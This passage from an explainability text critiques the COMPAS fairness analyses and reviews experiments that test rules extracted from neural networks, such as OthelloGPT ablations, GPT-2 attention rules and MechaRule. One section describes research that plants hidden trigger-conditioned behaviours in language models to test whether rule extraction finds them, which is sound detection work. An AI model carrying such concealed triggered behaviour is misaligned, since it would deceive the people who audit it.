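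Definitions of fairness can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in one group go on to reoffend, and 300 of the 1,000 in another. A score labels 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second as high risk, and 70 per cent of those labels are correct in each group. A defender of the score can therefore say that its labels are equally reliable for both groups. But a critic can object that it wrongly labels 30 per cent of the people in the first group who don't reoffend (150 of 500), compared with 13 per cent in the second (90 of 700).

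In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) raised a different objection to ProPublica's regression, that it assumed each additional year of age changes the score by the same amount. Northpointe's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the total.

They tested this description by looking for the lowest score at each age. The lowest scores should belong to people with no criminal history whose current arrest is their first, and they should lie on a straight line. They form a curve instead. The general score falls by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50 and by 0.021 after that. (These are raw scores, before conversion to the published scale of 1 to 10.)

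Fitting a straight line to a curve can make race appear to matter. Suppose a score depends only on age and is 6 at age 20, 2 at age 40 and 1 at age 60. In one group, half the people are 20 and half are 60. Everyone in the other group is 40. Both groups have an average age of 40, but their average scores are 3.5 and 2. A regression with a straight line for age attributes the whole 1.5-point difference to group membership. With other age distributions, the same error can hide a real difference. The curve therefore shows that ProPublica's estimate is unreliable, but not how far off it is or in which direction.

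Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression and also found a large effect of race. They then subtracted the curved age effect from each COMPAS score, one for any new crime and one for violent crime, and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as a feature. The table gives the typical size of the prediction errors (the root mean square).

| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
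|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.463 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.461 | 0.447 |

Adding race reduced the errors by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. From this, Rudin and colleagues hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. They had none of the questionnaire's 12 items on work and education or its 10 on substance abuse, which they expected to be strongly correlated with race. Their best argument is that if those items had a large effect on the scores, race should have been a useful substitute for them, but it hardly improved the predictions.

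A feature can reduce error only slightly and still make a noticeable difference between groups. For the linear model of the general score, leaving out race raises the average squared error by 0.572² − 0.562², or about 0.011. If race is a single yes-or-no feature, its variance is at most 0.25, so by the earlier formula for removing a feature from a linear model, its weight must be at least about √(0.011 / 0.25) = 0.21 points. For a defendant under 33, a difference of nearly four years in age has the same effect. This doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race, because race may be a proxy for some of the missing answers.

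Rudin and colleagues also argue that an accurate model containing race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on race, since they found almost equally accurate models without it. This is a fair criticism of ProPublica's regression. But an accurate model that omits a feature doesn't prove that the original ignores it either, as with the two analysts of the loan decisions. Rudin and colleagues mention a separate analysis by Fisher and colleagues, which considers all the models that approximate COMPAS well and looks for those that depend most and least on race.

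ProPublica's stronger evidence is the difference in error rates, which doesn't depend on how anyone models age. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model based on age alone is just as unfair by that measure. They add that ProPublica adjusted for age and criminal history in its regression, so it presumably considered differences due to these features acceptable. Their reply is a good reason not to infer from the error rates that COMPAS uses race. But someone wrongly labelled high risk may suffer the same consequences whether the label came from race, age or an answer about work, so the difference can still be a reason to object to the score.

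The role of criminal history is also unclear. After subtracting the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the scores and the history items they had. They warn that COMPAS may rely more on other questions, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, whose answers could act as proxies for race. Some people with long criminal histories had the lowest possible score, which suggests that either Northpointe's description of COMPAS is wrong or the company had incorrect information about them.

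With the full formula and each defendant's answers, an outsider could change one input at a time to see whether race enters the formula directly and how much the questions about work affect the score. The outsider still wouldn't know why people gave those answers, or whether a difference in rearrest rates reflects what people did or how the police treated them.

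## Experiments that test extracted rules inside neural networks

Deleting a rule extracted from a neural network changes the description of the network but not the network itself. To test whether the rule describes how the network works, we have to change the network or its input and check whether the output changes as the rule predicts.

Clamping, described earlier, changes the input, but researchers with access to the network can also change its *neurons*, the individual numbers it computes on the way to an output. A neuron's value for a particular input is its *activation*. *Ablation* replaces that value, usually with zero or the neuron's average, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If a rule correctly describes which behaviour a neuron supports, ablating the neuron should disrupt that behaviour and leave others mostly intact.

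### Neurons in a model of a board game

OthelloGPT is a network with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The game's rules are known, so people can tell which patterns of pieces the network ought to detect. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the pieces on the board, the last move and the pieces it flipped.

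Each path through a tree that ends in a high activation becomes a rule, such as "if C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, the neuron is active". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A linear model and rules from RIPPER did worse.

These figures measure fidelity, so they don't show whether the network depends on the neurons. To test that, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values. The trees therefore preserve most of what the network depends on from these neurons, although this doesn't show that any particular rule is right.

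A finer test used two patterns for each of the 60 squares where a player can move, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. Either pattern makes a move to that square legal. The researchers chose one of the two at random as the target and zeroed the neurons whose rules matched it. They then compared positions that had only the target pattern with positions that had only the other one. The table shows how zeroing the neurons changed the probability that the network gave the legal move.

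| Effect of ablation | Target pattern, 60 squares | Other pattern, 60 squares | Target pattern, 48 squares | Other pattern, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The paper's abstract reports a 5- to 10-fold difference, but that figure excludes the 12 squares around the centre, where the results were poor. Over all 60 squares, large falls were three to four times as common for the target pattern. Singh and colleagues suggest that the central squares share more of their neurons' behaviour. That may be true, but they excluded these squares after seeing the results, so the figures for all 60 are safer to rely on.

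The rules also leave much unexplained. In 71 per cent of positions with the target pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves.

Accuracy does not reflect most of the ablation's effect. It was still 99.4 per cent afterwards, because a prediction counts as correct if every legal move ranks above every illegal one. Illegal moves have probabilities near zero, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above them.

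Even a tree that gives the correct rule for when a neuron is active doesn't show what the neuron does. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons whose trees best matched the condition "the piece on G2 has just flipped". Two of them passed on the information that G2 now belonged to the opponent, but the other two did something else.

### Behaviours planted in language models

Few tasks have rules as clear as Othello's. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) planted known behaviours in five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B, and tested whether rule extraction could find them. The models explained thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. Each model had also scored its topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or positive they were.

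One planted behaviour was to write a single sentence about topics with a commonness score of 4 or less and several paragraphs about the others. Another was to write long explanations of uncommon but fairly positive topics. The hardest was to use convoluted language for topics that scored 1, 3 or 5 for how many fields they spanned, but not 2 or 4. Pairing each planted condition with the output measures it affected, such as length and readability, gave 14 rules to find.

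Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, modifies RuleFit by using SHAP scores to favour important features when growing trees and selecting rules. The table shows how often the top-ranked rule matched the planted one exactly, averaged over the five models.

| Planted condition | Rules to find | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 3 | 40% | 67% |
| Several features together | 5 | 32% | 72% |
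| Includes separate ranges of a feature | 6 | 27% | 40% |
| All | 14 | 31% | 57% |

RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit almost disappears when we judge the top rule only by whether it picks out the right topics. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, RuleSHAP scored 0.76 and RuleFit 0.75. Most of the inexact rules were nearly right but had at least one wrong condition or threshold. A rule can therefore select almost the right cases but give the wrong reason, as the analysts' rules did for the loan decisions.

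RuleSHAP also produced about 1,550 rules per model, and most may matter very little. In one set for GPT-4o, the top rule for explanation length had a weight of 2,006 and the next had a weight of 111.

The design limits what the experiment shows about networks. A program outside the model checked each topic's scores and added an instruction to the prompt if they met the planted condition. The model only had to follow the instruction, so the extracted rules describe the outside program as much as the model. Rule extraction also used the same scores as the program, but a real hidden behaviour might depend on a property that nobody thought to score.

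Sovrano also applied extracted rules to Llama-3.1 8B without planting anything. One rule predicted subjective explanations and matched 173 topics. Telling the model to be objective about these topics reduced the average subjectivity of its explanations from 0.53 to 0.15. This puts the rule to practical use but tests it only weakly, because the same instruction might also make explanations of other topics more objective.

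### Rules about words in GPT-2

Dan Friedman (not the Jerome Friedman of RuleFit), Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied rules inside GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They concentrated on its *attention heads*, the components that combine information from different words in a text. For each word, a head computes a weighted sum of information from that word and the earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1.

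They described a head's output using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few components at a time. These components often correspond to something recognisable, such as words about cars. We'll call them *internal features* to distinguish them from features such as savings.

Under the simplest rules, an internal feature is active at one word if another particular word came earlier. For example, one feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier. Other rules have exceptions. One feature is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address, but an earlier "twitter" suppresses it.

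The exception arises because the attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose "://" has a weight of 0.6 and adds 1 unit to the feature per unit of weight, while the other words add nothing, so the total is 0.6. If we insert a word that attracts as much attention as all the others combined, every existing weight halves and the total falls to 0.3, even though the new word contributes nothing negative. "twitter" works in much the same way. Its own effect on the feature is close to zero (−0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://"), but it attracts more attention.

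The rule "if '://' came earlier and this word is 'com', the feature is active" holds only when no other word suppresses the feature. That condition is unwritten, as it is for a rule in an ordered list. Looking through texts where the feature is active won't reveal it, because the suppressing word will usually be missing from them.

Friedman and colleagues found that about 100 of the simple rules described most features well, though the rules were less accurate in higher layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it. The researchers acknowledge that random texts rarely resemble the activating ones closely enough to expose a rule that is too broad. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a simple rule also contained a distracting word.

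The researchers tested the exceptions by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the beginning of texts that matched a rule. Activation fell further with each copy, as predicted. This experiment changed the input instead of the network and covered only the first layer. The paper doesn't describe a comparison with neutral words, which would also take some attention away from the other words in the text, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from the particular word and how much from making the text longer.

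It is also unclear how common these exceptions are. The paper puts the share of first-layer features with a distracting word at over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. It adds that they are more common in higher layers.

### Neurons that affect arithmetic

The OthelloGPT rules predict when a neuron is active. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) present a different method, MechaRule, in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. It learns rules that predict when ablating a neuron changes the model's answer, so the rules describe the neuron's causal effect.

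One experiment tested three language models on arithmetic problems with numbers up to 299. A language model proposed conditions that might separate correct answers from wrong ones, such as "the first number is divisible by 3", and RuleSHAP combined them into rules. Each rule divided the problems into those it matched and those it didn't.

MechaRule then searches for influential neurons. Ablating tens of thousands one at a time is slow, so it ablates a large group together. If this changes few answers, the method discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half, continuing until it reaches single neurons. It keeps a neuron if ablation might change at least 20 per cent of the answers on either side of the division. Finally, RuleSHAP learns which answers each neuron's ablation changes.

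| Result | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved before ablation | 71.8% | 55.2% | 2.0% |
| Influential neurons found | 135 | 40 | 310 |
| Neurons with a good rule on held-out problems | 114 | 12 | 115 |
| Neurons with a good rule on all problems | 41 | 10 | 224 |
| Correct answers that at least one ablation makes wrong | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers that at least one ablation corrects | 72.8% | 48.6% | 11.7% |

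The 100 per cent figures are less impressive than they look, because a correct answer counts if any one of the neurons found can change it. If 40 neurons each changed a random 20 per cent of answers, only about 1 in 7,500 answers (0.8⁴⁰) would remain unchanged. For GPT-J, the figure also covers only the 2 per cent of problems that the model solved.

Rules that predict the effects of ablation on new problems are better evidence. But the number of neurons with a good rule depends heavily on how the rules are selected and scored. Using all the problems for both steps lowers the number from 114 to 41 for Qwen2-7B and raises it from 115 to 224 for GPT-J.

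A large effect needn't support a specific rule either. Ablating a single neuron in an early layer of Qwen2-7B cut the model's accuracy on the tested questions from 100 per cent to at most 3 per cent. The model evidently needs that neuron for arithmetic, but such general damage is little reason to connect the neuron with divisibility by 3 or any other narrow condition.

MechaRule's search works much better for neurons that support correct answers than for those that cause errors. Sovrano and colleagues checked the search for one of the rules by ablating every candidate neuron individually. In Qwen2-7B, the search had found 120 of the 160 neurons whose ablation spoiled correct answers, including all 48 with the strongest effects, with 2 per cent as many ablations as the check. But it had found only 11 of the 168 whose ablation corrected errors. Ablating one of these neurons may correct an answer,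 but ablating a group can also remove neurons that the correct answer needs. The group then appears to have no useful effect, and the search discards it.

### Why removing a part may change little

Networks contain backup causes, as the loan list does, but they aren't always separate rules.

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) built a language model of 125 million parameters in which some neurons, or *units*, are logical formulas by design, so nobody needs to extract their rules. Each formula combines two values, A and B, which lie between 0 and 1. A × B means "A and B", and A × (1 − B) means "A and not B".

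Oskin reports that the network uses the internal features its readable units track, although the units are individually redundant. Removing one unit may therefore have little effect even when its feature matters, because the rest of the network still has the information.

A readable formula can also contain a condition that, like the redundant conditions in decision trees, does not affect which cases the formula distinguishes. If B is always 0.5, both "A and B" and "A and not B" equal half of A, so the unit responds only to A. In three later versions of the model, between 43 and 49 per cent of the logical units had one nearly constant value.

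Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested redundancy in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". The correct next word is the name that appears only once, here "Anna". Munigety used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that responded strongly to particular names. Before any features were removed, the model ranked the correct name above the other in every test sentence. With fifteen of these features removed together, it was still correct on 98 per cent of sentences.

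The features still had an effect. GPT-2 gives each possible next word a score called a *logit*, and a difference of d between two logits makes one word eᵈ times as likely as the other. The right name's logit was 3.73 higher on average than the wrong name's, which makes the right name about 42 times as likely. Removing a name's feature reduced the preference for that name by about 0.7, which would lower the ratio from 42 to about 21 and leave the answer unchanged.

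The fifteen features accounted for only 31 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7 per cent for the full autoencoder, so most of the information remained. Less may also have changed in each sentence than the number fifteen suggests. If each feature responds mainly to one name, only one or two matter for any pair of names.

Features that distinguished names more sharply tended to have smaller effects when removed (correlation −0.56). Choosing features by how clearly they respond to something may therefore miss the ones that affect the output most.

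A better test of a redundant feature is to remove it from every unit that carries it. Singh and colleagues did something similar with the state of the board in OthelloGPT. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to read from the activations after layer 5 whether a square was empty and, if not, whose piece was on it. It was right 99.4 per cent of the time. They then removed from the activations the weighted combinations of neurons, or *directions*, that the probe relied on. A new probe trained on the altered activations was right 33 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among three options.

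So no simple backup copy of the board remained at that point in the network, even though the information had been spread over many neurons. The test measured whether a probe could read the board, not whether the network still made legal moves, so it doesn't establish how much the network relied on those directions.

### How far the comparison with backup rules goes

The comparison explains why the effects of single removals can be misleading. Joint deletion, which works for correlated features in a rule set, can also reveal backups in a network, or components that are needed together. In one group of 860 neurons in Qwen2-7B, ablating one neuron spoiled 46 per cent of a set of correct answers, and ablating another spoiled 57 per cent. Ablating the whole group spoiled only 61 per cent. If the group's ablation spoiled every answer that either neuron's did, at least 46 + 57 − 61 = 42 per cent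 of the answers depended on both neurons. The two neurons therefore resemble two conditions in the same rule more than two rules that can replace each other.

Adding a cause instead of removing one also avoids the problem of backups. The loan list approves an unemployed applicant who has neither a missed payment nor low savings. Adding a missed payment changes the decision to a refusal, which shows that a missed payment can be enough to cause one.

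In a similar test, Munigety ran GPT-2 on pairs of sentences that differed only in the names, then copied the output of one attention head from the first run into the second. Copying a single head in layer 9 closed the whole gap in preference between the two runs (a recovery of 1.02, where 1 is the full gap). The head's output was enough to change the preference, but this test doesn't show whether the model needed that head.

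The comparison between rule sets and networks fails partly because a network's backups may be in combinations of neurons that nobody has examined. Even a large joint ablation can therefore miss some, whereas we can list all the backups in a rule set by checking which remaining rules match.

Removing parts of a network also has gradual effects. In the loan list, one surviving refusal rule is enough to reject the applicant, but GPT-2 still gives the right name if its remaining parts score that name even slightly above the wrong one. The answer can therefore stay the same after a deletion that greatly reduces the right name's lead, so researchers should also measure the change in probabilities or logits.

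Researchers can change a network in ways that no rule expresses. They can halve a neuron's activation, remove a direction, or replace an activation only while the model is writing its answer, as in the MechaRule experiments. These changes can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, so a wrong answer may come from that artificial state rather than from the loss of whatever the rule describes. Sovrano and colleagues warn that replacing activations with zeros or averages can have such side effects. Shuffling features in the loan data creates a similar problem, but an impossible applicant is much easier to recognise than an impossible set of activations.

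### Controls for general damage

Removing parts of a network often makes it perform worse, whatever those parts do. To show that particular features matter, researchers can compare the damage from removing them with the damage from removing the same number of random features. The random features should be about as active as the ones being tested, because removing features that are nearly always inactive changes very little.

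Oskin's control compares the logical units in a layer with an equally large random selection of ordinary units. Training makes the parts of a network depend on each other more, so removing any large block can become more harmful as training continues. Without the control, one might mistake this effect for evidence that the logical units were becoming more important.

Singh and colleagues used a different control. They removed the same neurons but compared the effects at positions with different patterns. General damage should affect both kinds of position, so the larger effect on the target pattern supports the rules. Removing randomly selected neurons would instead test whether the trees find more important neurons than chance does.

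For single neurons, the exhaustive ablations in the MechaRule study serve as a random control. Only 38 of about 43,000 candidates in Qwen2-1.5B spoiled enough correct answers when ablated to reach the 20 per cent threshold, so a randomly chosen neuron would almost never qualify. Sovrano and colleagues also tried starting the search from false rules, made by shuffling the labels for correct and wrong answers. This control tests whether sensible rules help the search, but they report its results only for arithmetic and another task combined.

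The same kind of control is useful for rule deletion. Deleting the two missed-payment rules from the loan list changes 275 decisions. Of the six ways to delete two of the four rules, three change 275 decisions, and the average across all six is 187.5. The count of 275 therefore doesn't show that missed payments play an unusually large role.

### Small models and current ones

OthelloGPT, GPT-2 small and Oskin's model are tiny by current standards, and the largest model in the MechaRule experiments has 7 billion parameters. Sovrano tested larger models, but only through their prompts and outputs. None of these studies changes the internals of a current large model to check rules extracted from it.

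Some conclusions don't depend on a model's size. A single network with redundant units is enough to show that a small effect from removing one unit doesn't prove that its feature is unused. Concluding from a small effect that a larger model doesn't use a feature requires evidence that the model has no backups for the removed unit.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Almost half the neurons in one layer of OthelloGPT fit short rules, but Othello has exact rules and the researchers could give the trees a complete description of the board. No comparable description exists for ordinary language. Even within GPT-2 small, simple rules worked less well in higher layers.

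Munigety cites work on three larger models, all from Anthropic, that describes activations in ordinary language instead of rules. One network writes the description and another tries to rebuild the activations from it. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. But the descriptions also included false claims about the text given to the model, and further training didn't make these less frequent. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that every statement in the description is true, just as high fidelity doesn't guarantee that every extracted rule is true.

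Testing these statements by ablation requires access to the model's activations. Companies often keep their largest models private, so outside researchers can usually change only the input.
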